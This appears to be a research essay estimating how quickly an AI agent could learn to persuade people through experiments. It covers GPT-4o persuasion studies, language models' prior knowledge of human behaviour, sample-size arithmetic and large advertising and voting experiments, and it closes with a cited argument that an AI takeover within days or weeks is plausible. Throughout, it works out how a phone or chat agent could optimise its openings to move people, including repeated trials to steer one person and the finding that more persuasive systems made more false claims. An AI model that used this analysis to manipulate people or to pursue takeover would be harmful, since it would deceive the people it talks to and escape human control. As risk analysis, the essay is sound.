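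In one part of their study, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to build a version of GPT-4o that predicted how much a reply would change the person's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is a simple form of model-based learning that chooses one reply at a time. At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations would take almost a year if held one after another.

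| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Response model, with open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Response model, with leading commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Personal data about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing in the original training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |

The response model made the open models (which anyone can download and modify) almost a third more persuasive. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, became at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. So data on how people respond can partly make up for a weaker model. But training the open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect.

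The much smaller gain for the commercial models is harder to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the response model has less variation to choose from. They also restricted it to replies written under the same instructions, and a system with a wider choice might gain more. These figures measure one way of using the data, and a better method might produce a larger gain from the same 56,283 conversations.

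Ordinary product development had a larger effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two are about the same size. OpenAI doesn't disclose what it changed in training, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from data on people.

The study also compared eight sets of instructions, several of them based on psychological theories of persuasion. None of the theory-based ones worked as well as asking the model to provide facts and evidence, and some did worse than simply asking it to be persuasive. This suggests that an agent could become quite persuasive without knowing much psychology. It doesn't show that the theories are wrong, since people might use them better than a language model does.

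More persuasive systems also tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most effective conditions would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. About 30% of the factual claims in those conversations would be inaccurate, up from 16%. The inaccuracy may be a side effect, because telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

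One month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion. An agent that learned only from ratings taken right after a conversation would overestimate its lasting influence more than twofold.

### Does more knowledge keep buying more influence?

Knowing more about each person seems to help little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some systems the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and sometimes nine facts such as age and political party. They tried several ways of using this information, and none added more than one point.

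Personal data help an agent steer people only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose argument A moves half of people by 10 points and the other half by 8, and argument B does the reverse. An agent that knows nothing about individuals gets an average of 9 points from either argument, and one that knows each person's group gets 10. If A moved everyone by 10 points and B moved everyone by 8, personal data wouldn't help. The small gain in the experiment suggests that people mostly respond to the same arguments.

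*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) appears to disagree. It calls personalisation a decisive factor, citing an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants. GPT-4 had a success rate of 64.4% when it had personal information, and its odds of persuading people were 81.2% higher than those of human persuaders who had none. These figures are probably the same result, since a success rate of 64.4% means odds of 1.81 to one. Because the comparison changes both the persuader and the information, it can't show how much the information contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this better by comparing AI systems with and without personal data.

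Even without personal data, the models in this test could read what people wrote during the conversation and adapt to it. The 0.4 points therefore measure only the value of knowing a few more facts beforehand, not of everything an agent might learn about someone. We can also infer little from the result about an agent that has talked to the same person every day for a year.

The returns to model size diminish as well. The predicted gain is 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing, so the second 1.6 points would require ten times as much computing as the first. An earlier study by several of the same researchers also found diminishing returns to size for single written messages, according to Bocconi University.

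Results from 2026 suggest that AI persuasion hasn't reached its limit. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. In the first, conversations with a model raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the models raised support by 13.6 points, compared with about 6 for an advert from an earlier study. These are changes in the share of people who took a side, so they aren't comparable with the points on Hackenburg and colleagues' scale. The videos lasted a minute at most, whereas a typical conversation had seven turns, so some of the advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.

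*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000. They stayed ahead after the experts had trained with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI. So it is possible to be more persuasive than the best human persuaders. But the study didn't measure how much more persuasive an AI system would become with more data.

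Lessons about persuasion may also fail to carry over from one agent to another. Chen and colleagues reused the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 study, which was to provide facts and evidence. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT considerably less so. In their first experiment, GPT-4.1 changed 17% of people's positions with a plain instruction and 13% with the facts-and-evidence instruction. An agent that learns what works on people is therefore partly learning what works for itself, and it might have to repeat some trials after an upgrade.

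Human behavior may also limit persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may be hard to persuade beyond a certain point, and that outside a paid study, few may want to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a machine. An agent could therefore know what would persuade someone but not get the chance to say it.

A small average effect can also include large effects on a few people. If personal data moved 2% of people by 20 points and no one else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, about what the 2025 study found. Hackenburg and colleagues think it more likely that people differ little in how they respond, but the average alone can't rule out a small, very susceptible group. Finding such a group would do little for an agent that needed to persuade most voters, but it could greatly help one that needed the help of only one or two people.

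## How much does prior knowledge shorten the learning?

Prior knowledge can greatly shorten the early part of the learning. An agent that starts from nothing needs about 385 calls to estimate, to within five percentage points, what share of people will say yes to a call. If its prior knowledge is as informative as 300 calls, it needs only about 85. A language model's knowledge of people is as informative as hundreds of observations on some questions but adds almost nothing on others. An agent that trusts wrong knowledge too much can need more calls than one that starts from nothing.

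### Three agents

This section compares three versions of the phone agent. The *blank agent* knows nothing about people. The *reader* is a language model trained on human writing, including sales manuals, complaints about cold callers and a lot of psychology. The *fitted agent* is the reader trained further on records of what people did in experiments, which is how Binz and colleagues made Centaur.

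The blank agent has to learn which details people respond to as well as how they respond. The hour of a call might matter, or the caller's tone, or the last digit of the phone number, and the agent has no reason to rule any of them out. The reader would rule out the last digit immediately. If its reading narrows a million theories to a thousand, it needs only half as much information to find the right one, and so about half as many trials.

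Nobody has tested a truly blank agent on people. The studies below compare language models with statistical methods that start without data, but researchers chose which facts about each person those methods would use. The comparisons therefore probably understate how far a blank agent would be behind the language models.

### What a language model is worth in people

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, express a model's prior knowledge as an *equivalent sample size*. This is the smallest number of observations, N, at which a standard learning method trained on those observations predicts at least as well as the language model does without them:

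N* = min{N : e(N) ≤ e(model)},

where e(N) is the method's average error after N observations and e(model) is the language model's error. If N* is 1, the model's knowledge gives it no advantage. If the method never catches up, N* is infinite.

Researchers measured this for GPT-4 using a long-running survey of American households. GPT-4 was given a description of each person, such as a married 37-year-old man in Tennessee with one child and an engineering job, and had to predict whether the person owned or rented their home. In other tasks, it predicted hourly wages, drinking and smoking. The researchers compared GPT-4 with a form of regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

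| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Equivalent sample size, lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 24% of people | 590 to 676 |
| Drinking | 40% of people | 41 to 59 |
| Hourly wage | 12.50 dollars | 17 to 20 |
| Smoking | 23% of people | 1 |

The two figures in each range are for the two competing methods. Each figure is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, so the true value could be higher.

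GPT-4 made about as many mistakes on smoking as on home ownership, but even a very crude method does well on smoking because most people don't smoke. If one person in eight smokes, a method that predicts everyone will match a single person in the data will be wrong about 22% of the time. Home ownership depends on age, marriage, income and much else. People often write about these connections, and a method that starts without them needs data from hundreds of households to learn how they combine. For wages, GPT-4 can probably rank jobs by pay but is less accurate about the exact amounts.

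The equivalent sample size therefore depends on how quickly the competing method learns, as well as on what the language model knows. GPT-4 is now old, and a newer model might be equivalent to a larger sample. Gao and colleagues show how to define the same measure for the effect of a treatment, but these four figures are about people's existing circumstances and habits. They don't measure how much the model knows about what will happen when it tries something on somebody.

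Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use a different definition. Suppose 40% of people would say yes to a question, but a model simulating them says yes 60% of the time. With ten simulated answers, the margin of error is wide enough to include 40%, but with a thousand it narrows around 60% and excludes the true figure. Huang and colleagues look for the largest number of simulated answers that doesn't make the margin of error miss the truth too often, and use it to calculate how many real respondents the model can stand in for.

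On American opinion questions, GPT-4o was the best of eight models, and its answers were about as informative as those of 58 people. On whether schoolchildren would answer a maths question correctly, every model's answers were about as informative as those of 20 people or fewer. A random sample of 58 people measures an evenly split yes-or-no question to within about 13 percentage points, and a sample of 20 to within about 22.

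These numbers can't be compared directly with those from Gao and colleagues. Knowing that married people often own homes and young people rarely do helps predict whether a given person owns one, even if the model's estimate of the overall share of owners is somewhat wrong. Huang and colleagues test only the overall share. In both studies, the same model's usefulness varies greatly with the question, so a single score for a language model's knowledge of people wouldn't mean much.

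### From 385 calls to 85

The figure of 385 comes from the usual margin of error for a share p estimated from n people:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n ).

The margin of error is widest when p is one half. A margin of 0.05 then requires n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385 calls. If prior knowledge is worth 300 observations, the agent still needs 85 calls. If it is worth 58, as GPT-4o's was on opinion questions, the agent needs 327. For an agent that expects half of people to say yes, knowledge worth 300 observations is like starting the count at 150 yeses and 150 refusals before making any calls.

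The saving matters less as the agent needs more precision. Measuring the same share to within one point would take about 9,600 calls, so making 300 fewer would reduce the total by only 3%. The reader's advantage is therefore greatest when a rough answer is enough, and much smaller when the agent must choose between two openings that work almost equally well.

The subtraction also assumes that prior knowledge contains only random sampling error, whose likely size the agent can calculate from the sample size. On a particular question, a language model can be wrong by much more than that because of systematic errors.

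### Forecasting experiments the model has not seen

For an agent that wants to change what people do, it is more useful to know how much difference an action will make. The most direct way to test whether a language model already has this knowledge is to describe an experiment to it and compare its forecast with the result.

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as various Americans would under each condition, and used the difference in its answers between conditions as its forecast of the effect. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social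 Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), found a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training ended, so memorized results can't explain it.

GPT-4 was better at ranking treatments than at estimating the size of their effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that its estimates were about twice the real size. If this error is consistent, it is easy to correct, because the agent has to learn only one number. A few real experiments might be enough to show that it should halve its forecasts. On a second set of 15 very large studies, GPT-4's forecasts correlated less strongly with the real effects, but still about as well as those of expert forecasters.

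Bickley also describes a test by Ashokkumar and colleagues of whether GPT-4 could pick out social media posts likely to make people less willing to have a COVID vaccine. This ability is more worrying because a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone find the most damaging ones in an existing set. An agent that had it could discard most of its weak options before trying anything on a real person.

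Newer models can forecast effect sizes fairly well without acting out each participant. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the public plans of economics experiments and asked them to forecast the effects directly, without web access. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers that came out after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (SD). For a yes-or-no outcome where half of people say yes, one SD is 50 percentage points, so this error would be about 2.7 points.

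Most treatments don't do much, so even a forecast of "no effect" will usually be close. Vivalt therefore compares GPT-6 Astra with two simple rules, using the average squared error, which penalises large misses:

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always zero | 0.040 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was a little over half that of always predicting zero. Part of that error comes from noise in the experimental results. On the papers where Vivalt could subtract this noise, the model's error was 0.015, compared with 0.038 for always predicting zero.

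An experiment with n people in each of two groups has a squared error of roughly 2/n from chance alone. The model's forecasts, with a squared error of 0.015, are therefore about as accurate as an experiment with 140 people per group, or 280 in total. Predicting zero every time, which uses only the knowledge that most treatments do little, is about as accurate as an experiment with 50 per group, or 100 in total. These comparisons use average errors, and a few badly forecast papers account for much of the error, so the typical forecast is equivalent to a larger experiment.

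The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time. Results with wider ranges were generally harder to predict, so an agent could use the ranges to save its trials for actions whose effects it can't forecast.

Leaked results are unlikely to explain much of this accuracy. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures and asked the models to report any results they recalled. The models reported no results for the papers in the study, but they did report results for some papers she had already excluded. The forecasts also beat the other papers' average after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models predicted best.

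The selection of questions is a bigger limitation. Vivalt's method produced 14,103 questions from 39 papers, but only 1,459 passed every check, mostly because the papers didn't report a clearly matching result. She also favoured experiments with detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer. The preference for detailed plans may matter less for an agent forecasting its own trials, since it can describe them in as much detail as it likes.

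### Adding records of experiments

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) took two small language models already trained on text and trained them further on most of SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 Americans in 210 experiments. They measured how far the predicted spread of answers was from the real one, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match.

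| What the model had not seen | Before fitting | After fitting | Guessing evenly across the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole study | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.203 |
| The outcome question | 0.224 | 0.114 | 0.165 |
| The experimental condition | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.180 |

Before fitting, the small models did no better than giving every answer on the scale equal weight. Fitting reduced the distance by 26% for new studies and by 71% for new conditions in familiar studies. The second case is closer to the phone agent's position after a few weeks of work, when it needs to predict how a new opening will do with the same kind of people and the same final question.

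In the new studies, the model that best matched the spread of people's answers became slightly less accurate at predicting individuals' answers, falling from 72.9% to 69.5%. If answers vary widely around 4 on a seven-point scale, a model that always predicts 4 will have a low average error, while one that reproduces the variety will often be wrong about individuals. A different training method improved accuracy on individuals but did less to match the spread.

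The gains levelled off with data from about 10% of each study's participants, or roughly 190 people in a study of average size. Kolluri and colleagues suspect that larger models would keep improving with more data. For models of this size, another 1,700 people answering the same questions added little, so an agent collecting its own data might learn more by varying the situations.

A more recent model, Chiron, shows a larger gain in predicting experimental effects. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained it on questionnaires, personal writing and 63 experiments, then tested it on 15 other experiments. On the effects they could compare, Chiron's average error was 0.22 SD, compared with 0.80 SD for the same model without the extra training. Three leading general models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had errors between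 1.25 and 3.9 SD.

The leading models did worst because their simulated participants were too alike, which inflated the effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups divided by how much people vary within them. If a message raises the average rating by 0.3 points and people's ratings have an SD of 1.5, the effect is 0.2 SD. If the simulated ratings have an SD of only 0.3, the same change is an effect of 1 SD. Ye and colleagues attribute the lack of variation to the training that makes chatbots helpful and agreeable, which they say pushes them towards the most typical answer.

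This problem comes from asking a model to play the participants. Vivalt asked for the effect directly, and the average error was about 0.1 SD. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different experiments, but it suggests that a model can roughly predict a treatment's effect and still simulate the participants badly. An agent that needs a forecast might get much of Chiron's advantage by asking for the effect directly.

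Researchers rarely publish each participant's answers, so to train Chiron, Ye and colleagues took answers written by language models and edited them until the averages, spreads and effects matched the published ones. An agent could therefore learn from the summary figures in journals, without needing access to private records.

Chiron's advantage over other models was smaller on unfamiliar kinds of questionnaire. In kinds it had practised on, it predicted individuals' answers correctly 52% of the time, against 39% to 43% for the other models. In four kinds absent from its prediction training, it was right 39% of the time, against 31% to 37%. Oh and Gobet's results were even less encouraging, because a language model with no such training beat most of their fitted models on unfamiliar experiments.

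### Realistic answers, wrong effects

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) makes the strongest case against relying on simulated people. Suppose a message raises the average rating from 50 to 54. A simulation that predicts 53 both with and without the message is never more than 3 points off, but it finds no effect. A simulation that predicts 40 without the message and 44 with it is 10 points too low both times, but it gets the effect exactly right. Checking whether simulated answers look realistic would favour the first simulation.

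One study tested language models on data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 ways of changing attitudes and behaviour on climate change. The models predicted people's answers with an error of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 23 to 24 points of ordinary regression. But when predicting how much each treatment changed the answers, they were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for regression. Across countries, models and prompts, the two errors had a correlation of only 0.10.

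Choosing a method by how realistic its answers are could even make the results less accurate. Giving the models a few real answers from similar people produced the most realistic answers, but it increased the error in the treatment effects in eight of nine cases. For one outcome, in which participants could do some work to have trees planted, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8 to 44 points.

The models also overestimated how closely people's actions follow their stated beliefs. Belief in climate change and willingness to do the tree-planting work had a correlation of 0.11 among the real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 in the simulated answers, depending on the prompt. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the messages to reverse their arguments, the predicted effects on attitudes generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted effects on action followed no clear pattern. This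 would be a serious weakness for an agent whose reward depends on what people do.

Li and Ji used small, older models and didn't fit them to experiments, so their error figures are probably out of date. Their argument about checking still holds, but it doesn't undermine Vivalt's results, because she compared forecasts with real effects. An agent that has never made a call can't make that comparison, so it shouldn't treat convincing imaginary customers as evidence that its plan will work. It would need at least a few real trials to find out how good its forecasts are.

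Forecasts are also less reliable for some people than for others. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a study in which GPT-4 picked the right outcome for about 78% of published field experiments but did worse on experiments about gender or conducted outside the West. Bickley mentions that forecasts of the 70 survey experiments were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican Americans. Both patterns would follow if models are most accurate for the people who appear most often in their training data.

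Predicting how an effect changes from one group or setting to another is harder than predicting the effect itself. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. An agent can therefore rely more on what it has read when looking for the opening that works best overall than when choosing a different opening for each person.

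New situations are difficult for a similar reason. A model's prediction of how people will react to their tenth phone call from an AI is only a guess if its training text was written before most people had received one.

### When prior knowledge costs time

Suppose the reader expects 50% of people to say yes, and the true share is 60%. If it gives that expectation the weight of 300 calls and then makes 85 real ones, it will get about 51 yeses, and its estimate will be (150 + 51)/385, or 52%. It stops there because it believes it is within 5 points of the truth, but its estimate is 8 points too low.

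The table shows how many calls the agent would need to be within 5 points of the truth 95% of the time.

| Weight the agent gives its expectation | Calls needed if that weight is justified | Calls needed if the expectation is 10 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| None | 385 | 370 |
| 58 calls | 327 | 370 |
| 300 calls | 85 | 740 |

(The blank agent needs slightly fewer calls in the last column because a 60–40 split varies a little less than an even one.) A wrong expectation does almost no harm if the agent gives it the weight of 58 calls, but with a weight of 300, the agent needs twice as many calls as the blank agent. The agent with the expectation could check it against the results, but after 85 calls a 10-point gap between them would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it wouldn't be sure the expectation was wrong.

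More calls eventually correct the error here because the agent is using the opening it is wrong about. If it had ranked an opening so low that it never tried it, it would never get evidence about that opening. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, 2015) proves that this can happen even to AIXI, if it starts with the dogmatic prior, which makes it expect a bad outcome from leaving a script.

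Suppose the phone agent has a prior of this kind and is 99% sure that if it ever uses opening B, nobody will say yes to it again. Even if B would work every time in the remaining 1% of cases, the agent can expect at most one yes per hundred calls from trying it. If opening A does better than that, the agent will never switch. A thousand calls with A won't weaken its belief about B, because until the agent tries B, A works equally well whether or not that belief is true.

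Leike and Hutter built the same trap into AIXI's prior by giving a lot of weight to a world that behaves normally until the agent departs from a script. The script can be any computable one that keeps bringing in a minimum of reward. The prior still gives some weight to every other computable world, including the true one, so having the right theory in the prior doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever find it. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds that an agent choosing repeatedly among several options can get stuck on any option whose expected reward is above zero, however poor it is.

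This result concerns the worst possible prior, and nobody has shown that a language model's beliefs about people resemble it. But a milder version of the problem could occur. If everything the model has learned suggests that people hate calls on Sundays, it may never make one, and so won't discover that farmers prefer them.

Some deliberate exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy, since it would occasionally make the agent act as if the 1% possibility were true. The agent would then try B, and a single yes afterwards would disprove the fear. If the fear were correct, trying B would ruin the agent. But in reality, one bad call to a stranger can't make everyone else hang up, so an agent that phones thousands of people can usually test an opening on a few and lose very little.

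## How long would the experiments take in practice?

An agent with ten million conversations a day could detect a small difference between two openings in about two minutes. The same test on only one person would take about four months. If each result took a month to appear, ten tests in a row would take ten months, however many people the agent could reach.

### The rule of 16

Suppose the phone agent calls two groups of n people each, using opening A with one group and opening B with the other. People's responses vary with a standard deviation of σ, so the two averages will differ somewhat by chance. The typical size of that chance difference, its *standard error*, is σ√(2/n). From this, we can calculate in three steps how many people the agent needs to call.

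1. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The agent therefore counts a difference as real only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
2. They also usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (*80% power*). Results scatter around the true difference, and 80% of them are higher than a point 0.84 standard errors below it. The true difference therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.
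3. Dividing the true difference by σ gives the effect size, d. So d = 2.8 × √(2/n), and solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16/d² people per group.

Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the rule the same way. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, recommended memorising it for rough estimates. MRC CBU's *A quick guide to choice of sample sizes for Cohen's effect sizes* adds two people to each group, which makes little difference unless the effect is very large.

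| Effect size | Change in the share saying yes, if about half do | People per group | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 10 points | 400 | 800 |
| 0.05 SD | 2.5 points | 6,400 | 12,800 |
| 0.01 SD | 0.5 points | 160,000 | 320,000 |

An agent may not need this much certainty. The 5% threshold limits how often scientists announce effects that don't exist, but an agent loses nothing by choosing B over A if the two work equally well. If B is better by 0.05 SD, B will come out ahead 99.8% of the time after 6,400 calls with each opening. About 570 calls with each would be enough to pick B 80% of the time. The rule of 16 therefore overestimates how many calls an agent needs if it just wants more yeses, but is more appropriate if it plans to build further experiments on the result.

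### Testing many openings

Testing 16 openings with 6,400 calls each takes 102,400 calls. More comparisons also produce more false alarms. If the agent compares 16 new openings with its usual one and none makes a difference, there is roughly an even chance that at least one will appear to. A common correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which raises the number of calls needed per group from 16/d² to about 29/d².

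The agent can save calls by dropping weak openings early. Suppose it tries each of the 16 openings on 1,600 people, drops the worse half, tries the remaining eight on another 1,600 people each, and continues until one is left. This takes four rounds and 48,000 calls, less than half as many as before, and the two finalists still get 6,400 calls each. If one opening is 0.05 SD better than all the others, the agent has only about a 3% chance of dropping it in the first round. But the agent must wait for each round's results before starting the next, so this method takes longer if results arrive slowly.

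The agent could also save calls by varying several features at once. For each call, one coin toss could decide the tone, another the hour, and another whether the agent mentions a neighbour who has signed up. Every call then counts towards every comparison. The agent could test a thousand such features with about 38,000 calls, even after correcting for the number of comparisons, whereas testing them one at a time would take millions. This method finds only effects that hold on average across the other features. To detect an equally large difference between the effect of a friendly tone in the evening and its effect in the morning, the agent would need four times as many calls. The agent also can't combine two complete scripts in one call.

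### From trials to days

The total time is roughly

T = R × D + N/r,

where R is the number of rounds that must follow one another, D is the delay before the agent sees an outcome, N is the total number of trials and r is the number of trials per day. Two experiments count as separate rounds only if the second depends on the result of the first. AUTO-PSYCH's three rounds depended on each other in this way, and each took 25 to 48 minutes to collect data.

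Faster thinking shortens the planning time between rounds, which the formula leaves out. If a research team runs ten rounds, waiting 30 days for each result and spending seven analysing it, it needs 370 days. An agent that did the analysis instantly would still need 300. Better thinking can help more than faster thinking if it leads to experiments that need fewer trials or fewer rounds. Prior knowledge and simulation also reduce N, and sometimes R, because the agent can discard weak ideas before testing them on people. Reaching more people increases r.

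None of these speeds up a person's response. A nine-minute conversation still takes nine minutes, and an agent that wants to know whether someone still agrees a month later has to wait a month. It could measure an earlier outcome, as advertisers do when they count clicks instead of profits, but this can mislead it. Much of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured wore off within a month, so an agent that asked people straight after the conversation might favour arguments whose effects don't last.

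### One person, ten million people, or ten months

These three cases all involve an effect of 0.05 SD, which takes 12,800 trials to detect.

| Case | Trials per day | Rounds | Delay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 100 | 1 | None | 128 days |
| A large service | 10 million | 1 | None | 2 minutes |
| Ten successive rounds | Any number | 10 | 1 month | At least 10 months |

In the first case, the agent runs a trial on the same person about every ten minutes while she is awake. The figure of 128 days depends on her responses being independent, which they wouldn't be. She would remember earlier trials and might work out what the agent was doing. She might also change over the four months, as the students in Ahn and colleagues' study may have done over one month.

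Repeated trials on one person are even less useful for learning about people in general. If any two of her responses have a correlation of ρ, then m responses from her are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

responses from different people. With a correlation of 0.1, a million trials on her are worth fewer than ten strangers. For an agent that only wants to steer her, repetition has an advantage, because comparing her responses to A with her own responses to B removes the differences between people. So 128 days could be too high or too low.

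In the second case, about 116 suitable conversations start every second. If each lasts nine minutes, the agent has all its results after 11 minutes. The same service could detect an effect of 0.01 SD with 46 minutes of traffic, and one of 0.001 SD with about three days' worth. Few organisations have an audience this large, but a 2010 experiment on Facebook included 61 million people in a single day.

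The third case takes ten months if the agent can't tell what it will want to test next until it sees each result. With enough people, it could sometimes shorten this by running every test it might need at the same time. If every test has two possible results, the agent would run the first test, both possible second tests, all four possible third tests and so on. Ten rounds would take 1,023 tests and 13 million trials, which is about a day and a third of the large service's traffic, and all the results would arrive a month later. But the agent would have to know in advance what it would test after each result, and a surprising result would mean designing a new test and waiting another month. The method also doesn't work if all ten steps have to happen to the same person, such as a series of growing commitments.

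### How small are real effects?

Some important effects are much smaller than 0.05 SD. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 online advertising experiments by large American retailers and financial firms. In a typical retail campaign, the adverts cost 14 cents per person. If the retailer makes 50 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales, the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Sales averaged $7 per person, but the SD was $75 because people bought rarely and spent a lot when they did. A campaign with that return would be very profitable, yet its effect on sales would be only 0.0047 SD.

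By the rule of 16, detecting that effect takes about 730,000 people per group. Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment with 2 million people would detect it about 95% of the time, using a looser 10% threshold for false alarms. One with 200,000 people would miss it 74% of the time.

Even the larger experiment would show only that the adverts had some effect. To distinguish a 25% return from breaking even, the retailer has to detect a difference of 7 cents, which takes 25 times as many people, or about 37 million in total. Finer questions, such as whether the return was 15% or −5%, typically need at least hundreds of millions of person-weeks of data. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), the published version of the paper, reports that the median confidence interval for the return was over 100 percentage points wide, enough to include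 both a 50% loss and a 50% profit.

An agent trying to make money would have the same problem with noise. It would learn much faster if it were trying to get people to say yes to something about half of them already accept, because yes-or-no answers can't vary as much as spending. Lewis and Rao note that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, where adverts could have larger effects relative to the noise.

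Conversations can also have much larger effects. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' study changed people's opinions by an average of 9.4 points out of 100. If opinions have an SD of 30 points, that is about 0.3 SD, and an experiment would need only about 160 people per group to detect it. But detecting the 0.4 points that personal data added would take about 90,000 people per group. An agent could quickly discover that conversation changes opinions, and then use nearly all its trials to test small improvements.

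The Facebook experiment shows that a small effect can be hard to measure even with a very large audience. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) studied American adults who used the site on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million saw a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Another 611,044 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,096 saw no message.

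The version with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with no message, with a standard error of 0.17. The version without pictures had no measurable effect. If about half of these people would have voted anyway, 0.39 points is about 0.008 SD, and the rule of 16 gives about 260,000 people per group. The full control group was larger than that, but Bond and colleagues could match only 6.3 million users, about one in ten, to public voting records. That left roughly 63,000 usable people in the control group. The 60 million people in the other group couldn't make up for this, because the precision of a comparison depends mostly on the smaller group. If the true effect is 0.39 points, an identical experiment would reach the 5% significance threshold only about 63% of the time.

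People also influence each other, so their responses aren't fully independent. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message added about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 among close friends of people who saw it. Since 98% of users saw the version with pictures, nearly everyone in the control group probably had friends who had seen it. Comparing the groups would miss any effect that reached both groups through friends. An agent experimenting on most of a population would find it hard to keep anyone unaffected by the experiment.

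The message went out on a single day, but testing it again in a national election meant waiting two years, and a larger sample could not shorten that wait. *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015), an AAAS conference abstract, describes the second trial, which included 120 million users during the 2012 elections.

### Can existing data replace the wait?

Researchers disagree about how much the need for experiments would slow a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, describes Bill Hibbard's argument that an AI would have to learn slowly because knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time. Sotala accepts that learning a skill requires feedback but argues that an AI could get much of that feedback from records.

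His main example is chess, where strong players spend more time studying published games than playing. They predict a grandmaster's next move, look it up, and if they were wrong, try to work out what they missed. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned by studying human games and playing against itself, with little play against people. An AI can also study many games at once.

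Sotala recognises that people are harder to simulate than board games. A program can simulate Go perfectly because it has all the rules, but its simulation of a person can only be as good as its current understanding of people, so it needs outside data to find its errors. He thinks recorded behaviour could supply this data. For example, an AI could read half of an online argument, predict the reply and check its prediction. Videos, mailing lists, forums and psychology papers are available to download, so the main constraint would be the time needed to find and process them. He concludes that the need for interaction wouldn't necessarily strongly limit how fast an AI learns, and that an AI takeover within days or weeks remains plausible.

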